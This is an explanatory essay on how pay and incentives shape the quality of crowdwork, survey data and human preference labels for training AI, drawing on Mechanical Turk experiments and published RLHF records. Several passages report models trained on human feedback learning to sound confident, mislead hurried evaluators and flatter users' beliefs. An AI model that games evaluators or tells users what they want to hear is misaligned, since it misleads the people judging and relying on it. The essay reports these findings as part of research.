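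People can organise survey fraud without AI. In April 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against eight people over a $10 million scheme to sell fabricated survey data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy*, senior leaders at the market research company Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by inventing responses. The conspirators paid people they called "ants" a nominal fee to pose as genuine respondents. One defendant, Frank Hayden, has pleaded guilty, according to the department's *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty*. At least two others have also pleaded guilty.

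Academic researchers had also bought data from the company. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, learned of the charges while finishing several papers. He had first worked with Op4G more than a decade earlier and had just used it for a survey on meditation in a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

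At Op4G, the main temptation was the money clients paid the company, rather than the money the company paid respondents. Paying genuine respondents more wouldn't have prevented the fraud, because the company was selling answers from people who pretended to be them. AI developers who buy labels through a vendor face a similar risk if the vendor earns more by delivering more labels and the developer can't see who produced them.

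## Experiments on pay and quality in online piecework

Experiments on crowdwork platforms reflect the choice facing a company that buys feedback better than surveys do, because researchers offer workers different amounts for the same task and then grade the answers. Many have used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers choose short tasks from a list that shows what each one pays. If a buyer dislikes the result and rejects it, the worker earns nothing for the task and her approval rating (the share of her past work that buyers have accepted) falls.

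### More work for more money

In an early experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) asked Mechanical Turk workers to put photographs from traffic cameras in the right order, at rates of up to 10 cents a set. Workers who were paid more sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) asked workers to look for malaria parasites in images of blood cells. Higher pay again didn't improve accuracy, but telling workers that the task would help other people did.

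When each person does more work, the dataset can change even if label quality stays the same. If a higher rate leads each contributor to do twice as many comparisons, 10,000 labels will come from half as many people, and each person's habits will carry twice the weight.

*The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) studied workers in the United States and India. According to a 2017 review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, the study found that pay generally had no effect on internal consistency, meaning how well a person's answers to similar questions fit together. This measure catches people who click at random but can miss someone who agrees with every statement, unless some of the statements contradict each other.

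By contrast, Robertson and Yoon found in *You Get What You Pay For* that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected Mechanical Turk workers' effort and attention.

### The proofreading experiment

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why such results conflict. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers corrected the spelling in an article of 500 to 700 words, to which the researchers had added 20 typos. Everyone accepted the task for $0.50. The researchers then randomly assigned each worker to get nothing more, an unconditional extra $1, or an extra $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. They also randomly chose which workers saw a promise that finding a single typo was enough to earn the $0.50.

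The table compares the average number of typos found with the result for workers who had only the $0.50 and no promise:

| Pay | No promise of acceptance | Promise of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | (baseline) | 1.5 fewer |
| $0.50 plus $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | about the same |
| $0.50 plus $1 for good work | 1.3 more | no clear change from the result without a promise |

Tripling everyone's pay improved the work, which was unexpected given Mason and Watts's results. The bonus for good work helped just as much and cost less, an average of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50. The gains were modest, and some only just reached statistical significance on one-sided tests, which are less strict than the usual two-sided tests.

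### Fear of rejection

Promising people that their work would be accepted made them less careful, at least when there was no bonus for quality. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers treat even an ordinary flat payment as if it depended on quality, because they fear the buyer will reject poor work.

The simple models of bonuses and golden questions assume that a contributor is sure of her base wage. Ho and colleagues add the worker's own beliefs about payment. If p is the base payment, b is the bonus and q is the quality of her work, she chooses the q that gives her the highest value of

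p × P(base payment, given q) + b × P(bonus, given q) − c(q)

where c(q) is what the effort costs her. If she is sure of the base payment, p makes no difference to how carefully she works. If she thinks the buyer might reject careless work, a larger p gives her more to lose.

Suppose a worker thinks she has an 80% chance of acceptance if she reads quickly and a 95% chance if she reads carefully, and that she would want 15 cents for the extra effort. With $0.50 at stake, careful reading raises her expected pay by 7.5 cents, so she reads quickly. With $1.50 at stake, the gain is 22.5 cents, so she reads carefully. If she also expects a rejection to hurt her reputation and cost her 75 cents in future work, careful reading is worth about 11 cents more, and she will do it even for $0.50.

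This would explain why higher pay often doesn't improve accuracy. If a task is easy, or the instructions make the standard clear, workers may already be doing enough to feel sure their work will be accepted.

But fear of rejection doesn't fully explain the proofreading results. Workers who had the promise had little reason to fear rejection, yet they still found about 1.5 more typos when everyone got the extra dollar. Perhaps they didn't believe the promise, or perhaps they worked harder because the pay seemed generous.

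Ho and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation, that workers were rewarding the buyer for a pleasant surprise. They randomly assigned 800 workers to four pay schemes before showing them the task, which was to judge whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as those who accepted $0.50 and then learned of an extra $1. Both groups did better than workers who earned only $0.50. Surprise therefore probably wasn't the cause, but people can also feel well treated by a generous rate they knew about all along.

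The workers who did best in this experiment were paid $0.50, plus $1 if they judged 80% of the pairs correctly. They did better even than workers guaranteed $1.50, so for this task, making the extra dollar depend on accuracy worked better than guaranteeing it.

### How large the bonus is and how hard it is to earn

In another proofreading experiment with 451 workers, a bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference, while bonuses of $0.50 and $1 improved the work. On average, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus.

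Ho and colleagues use this to explain two earlier results. One experiment offered bonuses of only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents and found little effect. Another compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on top of a base payment of 1 cent and found that the size of the bonus made no difference. Even the smallest of these bonuses was four times the base payment, so workers who were offered it may already have been putting in as much effort as they were willing to give.

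Workers found more typos than the control group when the pass mark was 25% or 75% of what others found, though the evidence for the 25% mark was weaker. A pass mark of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Each article had 20 added typos, so workers whose target was 25% of what others found needed to find at most five. Yet they found 1.9 more typos than workers whose stated target was five. The percentage group didn't know how many typos there were, so they may have aimed high to be safe.

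A vague standard could improve the data while making the terms less fair. Workers take extra care because they don't know what they have to do to earn the money, and those who need it most have the strongest reason to do more than the buyer requires.

### Whether effort can improve the answer

A bonus can improve quality only if trying harder leads to better answers. Ho and colleagues call such tasks "effort-responsive". They used time as a rough measure of effort and compared four tasks:

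| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus for quality help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Yes |
| Comparing pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | Little, if at all |
| Transcribing strongly accented speech | No clear link | No |

Workers copying handwriting got 95% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. In the speech task they got only 75% right, but listening again apparently didn't help people who couldn't understand the accent. For a task like that, a buyer would do better to find workers who know the accent.

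Four tasks can't establish a general rule, and the link between time spent and quality isn't necessarily causal, because conscientious people may both work slowly and spot more typos. Ho and colleagues suggest that a buyer start with a small pilot at a flat rate and check whether slower workers do better. The pilot would be harder to interpret now, because a worker could paste the article into a chatbot and find more typos in less time, so time would no longer be a good measure of effort.

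### Paying people to agree

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating how other workers would answer the same questions. The experiment used 3-cent bonuses. Of the four schemes that paid for performance, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others clearly beat the control group.

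A few cents seem too little to explain this, given the results of small bonuses in the proofreading task. Perhaps imagining other people's answers made workers reconsider their own. If so, a buyer might get some of the benefit by asking the question without attaching money to it, although Shaw and colleagues found that it worked in combination with pay.

### Fair pay

Mason and Watts also asked their workers what the task should have paid. Workers named more than they had received, and those paid at higher rates named higher sums. They seem to have used their own rate as an anchor, a starting point that influences later judgements. If the better-paid workers felt no more generously treated than the others, they had no more reason to work carefully for the buyer in return.

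Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work*, tested whether higher pay improves work because it seems fairer. They offered American workers either $0.40 or $1.00 for a job expected to take eight minutes, and analysed the results for 152 people. In one task, workers clicked a moving green button as often as they could for two minutes. The other task tested whether they had read an instruction to click on a title instead of answering a question. Afterwards, the workers rated the fairness of their pay.

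The better-paid group rated their pay as fairer (3.6 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale) but did no better at either task. Ye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that higher pay indirectly improved performance on the clicking task, because it raised perceived fairness, and each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with about 5.6 more clicks, against an average of 147.

That conclusion is too strong. By these figures, the rise in perceived fairness would account for about four extra clicks, but the better-paid group made slightly fewer clicks overall. Workers rated fairness after finishing, and one statement they rated was that their pay was justified given their performance. People who had clicked quickly may have agreed more readily, in which case performance affected the rating rather than the other way round. The researchers also ran the two pay levels at different times instead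 of randomly assigning people between them.

Some workers say fair pay is a reason to work carefully. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, a 2022 survey, one respondent said that people will probably rush an underpaid task but want to give good data in return for generous pay. A better experiment could test this by paying everyone $15 an hour and truthfully telling some workers about a similar project that pays $12 and others about one that pays $20. Since everyone would earn the same, any difference in their work would come from the comparison.

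Ye and colleagues suggest that platforms explain how they set their prices, which could make pay seem fairer without raising it. An honest explanation would help people decide whether to accept the work. But if the rate is unfair, persuading contributors that it is fair might improve the data while making it harder for them to recognise exploitation.

These experiments also do not test pay cuts. The contributors whom Mercor invited from a $21 project to a similar one at $16 knew what the work had paid before. They might resent the lower rate and take less care, even if a newcomer might find it acceptable.

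### People who depend on the income

The 2014 review *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation* describes an older survey in which Mechanical Turk was the main source of income for 27% of Indian workers and 12% of American workers. Needing the money could improve quality if workers double-check their answers because they fear having their work rejected, or reduce it if they expect no checks and rush to fit in more tasks.

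*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question more directly than most studies. The researchers paid 359 American workers $0.50, $1 or $2 for a questionnaire meant to take half an hour, and later invited them back for the same amount, twice as much or four times as much. They measured quality by attention checks, how often people gave the same answer many times in a row, and whether answers matched on the two occasions.

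Auer and colleagues conclude that pay had no substantial influence on quality, but people offered $2 did slightly better on the attention checks, and those who came back gave more consistent answers. The researchers also posted the offers one after another over several months, and people saw the pay before accepting, so the different offers may have attracted different people.

Pay had a much clearer effect on whether participants returned. Only 18% came back when both questionnaires paid $0.50, compared with 70% when the first paid $2 and the second $8. A company that wants the same contributors to label several versions of a model could lose most of them by paying too little, even if their labels are good.

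Auer and colleagues draw an ethical conclusion from the weak effect of pay on quality. If poorly paid people work about as well as others, buyers can't tell from the data that the pay is too low, and fair treatment depends on their conscience. The study's results don't show that people without other work will accept any terms, since about 30% of those without a job came back, compared with 45% of those with one. But being out of work isn't the same as depending on Mechanical Turk, so this is only weak evidence about dependence.

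Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Medvedev and colleagues (2024), in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, studied how much work people do for money and for other reasons. According to a summary published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they hired more than 8,000 people in six countries to check whether images contained a building. Everyone received a small fixed payment for rating ten images, and some could earn extra by rating more. The researchers also re-analysed an earlier experiment and found that money's advantage over other incentives was twice as large in the United States as in India.

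Money's advantage over the other incentives may have been smaller in India because those incentives worked better there, so the result doesn't show that money matters less to poorer workers. The workers had also secured their salary once they had rated ten images, so the experiment measured what they would do for a little more. It doesn't show how they would respond if a careless answer could cost them the day's pay. The outcome was the number of images rated, with no test of whether the ratings were right.

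### A comparison from November 2026

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro* (Hartmann, 2026), AI models and people decided whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. The human annotators included seven local students who had done well in linguistics and 41 Prolific crowdworkers who described themselves as skilled in English. The students were right 81% of the time and the crowdworkers 69%, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance. Hartmann reports having to disregard 23 of the 41 crowdworkers and mentions their inattentiveness.

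The 56% failure rate comes largely from the way Hartmann selected people. The first step removed anyone who did worse than chance on items that required them to look up the surrounding discussion. The second kept only the more accurate half of those who remained, so at least half the group would be discarded even if everyone worked carefully. The two steps left 20 of the 48 people, which means only about eight can have failed the first. They also removed five of the seven students.

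The first step was a weak test of attention. Each person saw four of these items, each with three possible answers, and needed at least two right to pass. Someone choosing at random would pass about 41% of the time.

The study can't show whether pay caused the problem, because every crowdworker earned the same £15 an hour. The students received 30 Swiss francs for about an hour's work, but they also differed from the crowdworkers in how Hartmann recruited them, what they knew about linguistics and which software they used. To isolate the effect of pay, a researcher would have to recruit people from one source, randomly offer them different rates and judge them all by a standard fixed in advance.

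A low price per label is also misleading when some workers are later excluded. The crowdworkers' labels cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 after Hartmann excluded those 23 people. The students' labels were cheaper than that, at $69. However, the $93 includes the cost of the excluded crowdworkers, while the $69 doesn't include the cost of any excluded students.

### Judgements without a right answer

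The finding that people do more work when they are paid more probably applies to preference labels too, since it doesn't depend on the task having a right answer. The findings about quality are harder to apply because they depend on what counts as a better answer.

Some comparisons are effort-responsive, meaning that more careful work can change the answer. A contributor who reads two summaries of a contract carefully may notice that one omits an important clause. If she is choosing between two birthday poems, rereading them may not change her mind, in which case a bonus for care would be wasted. A buyer can't plot time against accuracy for these comparisons, but could make a randomly chosen group of contributors wait two minutes before choosing. If their choices differ from everyone else's, haste is affecting the labels.

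Judging whether a document answers someone's search is more like preference labelling than finding typos is, and the evidence on whether higher pay improves these judgements is mixed. The 2014 review describes one study in which higher pay improved the judgements and another in which it changed only how long people took. It also warns that high pay can attract cheats as well as better-qualified workers, which makes checks more important.

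Political opinions are even closer to the feedback used to train AI. In *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) point out that the usual findings about pay come from work that a buyer can check and refuse to pay for. In their two experiments, one of them a simulated election campaign, the pay rate had no significant effect on the quality of participation. Nobody can reject participants' work over which candidate they prefer, so a higher rate gives them little extra reason to worry about how they answer.

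In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, thinking about other workers' answers brought people closer to the correct answer. On questions where people can reasonably disagree, the same scheme could penalise honest minority views, as expert checks and peer prediction can.

Participants can be marked wrong for good judgement even when a task has an official answer. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated them as referring to no specific person, which fitted another part of the instructions. These answers counted as errors, but they led Hartmann to revise the categories. A bonus for matching the answer key would have given participants a reason to ignore the inconsistency and answer "plural".

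Fear of rejection can push contributors towards the expected answer even without a bonus. A proofreader who wants the buyer to accept her work looks for more typos, which is what the buyer needs. A contributor comparing two answers about abortion may instead pick the one she expects the reviewer to prefer, especially if she couldn't pay her rent without the account.

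## What records of AI feedback show

Experiments on piecework can vary pay at random, but most of them measure things like typos and matching pictures. Published records of AI feedback cover real preference labels, and sometimes the models that developers trained on them, but the people who collected the labels seldom varied the pay. These records are therefore better evidence that feedback contains certain errors than of what caused them.

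Many of the detailed records are also several years old. Anthropic's recent disclosures list the jobs its paid workers do, but researchers studying the labels themselves often have to use older data. When a team at Meta looked for bias in human preferences in October 2026, one of the three public datasets it used was Anthropic's from 2022 (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*).

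### Who the contributors were and how often they agreed

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, researchers and labellers often disagreed about which answer was best. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI supervised its labellers more closely in its next project, on summarising text. The team trained them, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions and told them how they were doing. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the team also paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

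*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's lighter approach. Contributors from Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn, relying largely on their own ideas of what was helpful. The researchers spot-checked the contributors' writing but didn't screen contributors on their labels.

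| Project | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | Contributors with researchers | 73% |
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | Contributors with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contributors who supplied training data, with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contributors who supplied none, with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Contributors with researchers | 63% |

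Anthropic's contributors agreed with the researchers 63% of the time, and those in OpenAI's summary project agreed 73% of the time. Choosing between two answers at random would produce 50% agreement.

The ten-point gap could be due to differences in pay, instructions, supervision or subject matter. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task rather than by the hour. The subject matter may also have mattered, because two summaries of one article are probably easier to compare than two replies in an open-ended chat.

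Disagreement is not always due to carelessness. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest summaries and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Combining the votes of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if some of the disagreement was random error.

The InstructGPT figures are a reason for caution about what screening achieves. OpenAI chose the contributors who supplied training data partly because they agreed with its researchers. Members of a comparison group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened contributors did.

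Changing the question can also change how often people agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 62% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, with the rest of the labelling procedure unchanged, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Contributors asked for one verdict on a useful but risky answer have to decide for themselves how much each quality counts, and they don't all decide the same way.

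Agreement is also low in newer work. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, 468 people on Prolific assessed 900 answers. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while an AI model's agreement with the average person was 0.58. The researchers suspected, but didn't test, that contributors knew too little about the subjects or spent too little time on each answer. Better pay might have led them to spend more time, but it wouldn't have given them the knowledge.

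Ouyang and colleagues are unusually direct about the role of employment, writing that their labellers' preferences were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them, and by the fact that the labellers received them "as a paid job". In their survey of the labellers, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral. That is mildly reassuring about exploitation, but fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors replied, and people who had left or were unhappy may have been less likely to.

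### A few people can supply most of the data

Bai and co-authors found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of their early data, an average of about 4% each. A habit that would barely affect the results of a survey of thousands, such as a fondness for bullet points, could noticeably affect a reward model trained on labels from so few people.

A minority of participants also produced most of Anthropic's red-teaming data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 Americans. About 50 of them made some 80% of the attempts, an average of over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else.

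Having a few people do most of the work does less harm in red-teaming, where one person's discovery is enough to expose a flaw. The researchers found that differences between individual contributors didn't explain their main results. The larger problem is that such a group leaves some attacks untried. Anthropic's staff knew of successful kinds of attack that were missing from the data, and none of the contributors had tested the models' ability to write harmful code.

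Payment probably explains part of the concentration. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Contributors could complete at least two sets an hour and do as many as they liked. Some used a template, changing a word or two for each new attempt. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. The explanation is plausible, because a template lets someone paid per set earn more per hour, but they had no comparable group on hourly pay to test it against.

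Bai and co-authors come closest to comparing the two forms of payment. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms like Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, while people on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster. Economic theory predicts this pattern, but they were reporting an informal impression, and the two platforms attract different people.

Anthropic also raised the pay when one version of the model took longer to reply. Contributors were paid by the task, so the delay cut their hourly earnings, and they complained. Without a way to complain, they would have had a reason to make up the lost time by reading less.

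Some projects have recorded hours instead of tasks. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming project, reports 1,614 hours of attacks and 1,622 hours of labelling. The participants all lived in the United States and were paid at least the local living wage. Hours are more useful than a price per task, which doesn't show how long the work took.

Working more hours doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as a good attack. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to judge whether the attacks in 1,000 of their transcripts had succeeded, and agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance. In some attempts, attackers asked for technical information that they and the reviewers may have been unable to check. A buyer who paid a bonus for each success would therefore sometimes be paying for convincing but made-up information.

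### Confident answers hide mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what people notice when they judge an answer. One group of Prolific contributors gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked specific faults, such as factual errors or repetition. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and much more than factual errors did.

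The researchers then told the models to answer either cautiously or with great authority, and hid this instruction from the contributors. They checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Contributors missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Confident answers also got higher overall scores. The correlation between perceived assertiveness and quality was 0.68, though this could be partly because better answers justify more confidence.

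This error is systematic, so buying more labels won't remove it. A model trained on such labels can raise its score by sounding more confident. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

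Complete inattention doesn't explain the result. As a check, the researchers included answers to the wrong question, and contributors marked them down over 97% of the time. But contributors can pass this check by skimming, while finding a wrong date may take several minutes of searching.

Time pressure is therefore a likely cause, and low pay could contribute to it. When contributors are paid a fixed amount per answer, one who looks up every fact earns less per hour than one who trusts a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues suggest "trained and incentivized annotators" as a partial remedy, but they didn't test it. A bonus would help only if the buyer knew which answers contained errors and contributors could find those errors.

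Instructions can encourage the same failure. Anthropic told its contributors that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them. The resulting preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American elections well above an admission of ignorance. Some of these errors might have disappeared if the instructions had required contributors to open every link and the pay rate had allowed time for it.

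In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge answers to difficult reading and programming questions. Training on human feedback made the model's answers more convincing to these evaluators but no more correct. This is good evidence about hurried contributors, but it doesn't show how much a longer time limit, or better pay for using the extra time, would have helped.

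A developer can also cause errors in the opposite direction. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. If the labellers were following the instructions conscientiously, paying them to take more care would have made the hedging worse.

Length is a related but apparently smaller influence. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would matter less, but longer replies still scored somewhat higher. Length, formatting, refusals and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers paid £9 an hour, so contributors had little financial reason to save time by judging replies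 on length. Perhaps the extra words were useful because the replies were so short.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One explanation is that contributors reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined helpfulness labels collected by Anthropic. They described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how well each feature predicted the contributor's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Contributors also tended to prefer truthful replies.

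In this dataset the contributor wrote the messages herself, so she was also the user. A reply that matched the user's beliefs therefore matched her own, and her label may honestly record that she liked it. Under the definition of validity used here, the label is a valid record of her preference, but it becomes invalid if the developer treats it as evidence that the reply was right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker tendency when they compared this dataset with two others, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. An AI grader rated how far each answer went along with the user. The grader matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92% of test cases.

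| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid contributors | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time among both Anthropic's contributors and Chatbot Arena's visitors, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote without pay, so payment can't be necessary for this bias toward agreeable answers.

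Agreeing with someone is often right, and in many cases the user had said something true. Agreement is more worrying when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3-point advantage among Anthropic's contributors, and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

The researchers attribute the contrast in these figures to how each project collected its data and whom it asked. They recommend more representative contributors and a better balance of examples. Because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, the figures are only weak evidence that paid contributors are less easily flattered than volunteers. If they are, it is perhaps because contributors often invent a problem to fill a task, while a volunteer may ask about a real one, such as a quarrel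 with her sister. None of the three projects compared different rates of pay.

### Whose preferences the labels record

A careful, honest contributor can still be a poor guide to what other people want. Ouyang and colleagues' survey gives some idea of who shaped InstructGPT. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree.

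The researchers tested whether the reward model depended on particular people. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The models predicted the choices of labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. So the labels carried over well to similar contractors from the same vendors, but the test didn't measure how well they would carry over to people with very different backgrounds.

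*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of various groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than models without that training did. The contributors' education might explain part of this. Their wealth is a poor explanation, since most of the contributors surveyed weren't American and had taken freelance labelling work. The instructions given to contributors, the researchers' own judgements and the prompts written by OpenAI's customers could all have affected the models' answers too.

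PRISM shows the composition effect more clearly because it records who gave each rating. Its participants were born in 75 countries. One model dropped seven places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and another gained seven when they counted only those in Africa. Some of this was chance, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

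Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer who lets 100 people choose a model for everyone. In the American data, groups of men tended to choose models that the whole population liked less than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of white people chose models that did slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white.

Pay can affect who joins such a group. A rate of £9 an hour is worth far more in some countries than in others, so the same offer may attract mainly students in one place and experienced professionals in another. Differences in feedback between countries could partly reflect who found the offer worthwhile. Kirk and colleagues note that their participants were crowdworkers, whose incentives may differ from those of the wider population. They also list incentives, topics and the mix of people among the possible reasons their ranking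 differed from Chatbot Arena's.

Buyers also shape the pool through screening. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Many relied on improvised qualification tests and unchecked assumptions about workers. A higher pay rate may attract a broad range of applicants, but a test like this may then remove most of that variety.

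### Passing off a chatbot's work as one's own

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text. They point out that workers have a financial incentive to use a language model because it lets them finish more tasks.

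That estimate comes from a single task that suits chatbots particularly well. Pasting an abstract into a chatbot saves several minutes of reading and writing, but pasting in two answers to a simple question may take longer than choosing one. The temptation to use a chatbot is probably strongest for demonstrations, long technical comparisons and tasks that require a written explanation.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen responses written by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% said so. The paper also cites research in which 34% of people on Prolific said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

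The 44% figure is the share of researchers who noticed the problem at least once, so it doesn't directly measure how many contributors cheat. Researchers may also have missed cases or suspected innocent people. The most common clues were a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44, but people who write fluently or hurry could show the same signs without using AI. Nine of the researchers surveyed admitted using AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire, although nobody had asked them not to.

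Contributors can lose money because of these clues. Of the 44 researchers, 39% had rejected work they suspected was written with a chatbot, and 16% had withheld payment. Someone who needs the income may therefore learn to write less fluently or to wait before submitting. By contrast, 14% had kept suspected chatbot text in their data without treating it differently.

AI use is even harder to detect in labels than in text because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a choice between A and B has no writing style for a detector to examine. Their method of comparing contributors with one another and with a chatbot partly addresses this problem.

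Copying feedback from a chatbot defeats the purpose of buying human judgement, even if the copied feedback is accurate or, on some tasks, better than the contributor's own. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the blunter of two replies, but a popular chatbot always picks the gentler one. If a third of contributors copy the chatbot, only 40% of the labels will favour the blunter reply, and the developer will wrongly conclude that most people prefer the gentler one. The developer will also have paid human rates for opinions it could have bought far more cheaply from the chatbot.

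When people use an AI model to write demonstrations, the new model learns to imitate that model's prose. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted writing is more uniform, so the developer may believe it has collected the writing of hundreds of people when it has mostly collected one model's.

Raising a piece rate might not discourage chatbot use, because a chatbot lets workers finish more tasks and so multiplies their earnings whatever the rate. Hourly pay removes that incentive, though a bored worker might still use a chatbot to make the hour easier. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how common chatbot use was at one point in time and didn't vary the pay, so their results can't show which form of payment would discourage it.

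### The missing experiment on pay and models

To learn whether pay affects a finished model, researchers would have to randomly assign contributors different pay, train a model on each group's labels and compare the models. A non-exhaustive search found no such study. Existing work covers some of the steps between pay and a finished model.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested how instructions and pay affect labels. They randomly assigned 307 people to label images with clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. Clear rules improved accuracy by 14% over the vague standard, while the bonus improved it by about 3%. People with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, labeling about 87% of the images correctly, but they also took the longest.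 The study measured accuracy against right answers, which many preference labels don't have.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) examined how labels affect the models trained on them. It used AI to simulate contributors and flipped up to 35% of their labels at random. These random errors were the main cause of over-optimisation, in which further training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse. If low pay makes people label carelessly, this is one way it could harm the finished model.

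The same project shows how a piece rate can create that pressure. It paid real contributors $0.25 per comparison and aimed for $15 an hour, assuming most comparisons would take no more than a minute. Someone who spent two minutes on each would earn $7.50 an hour, and someone who spent 30 seconds would earn $30. The project didn't test whether the faster contributors gave worse labels.

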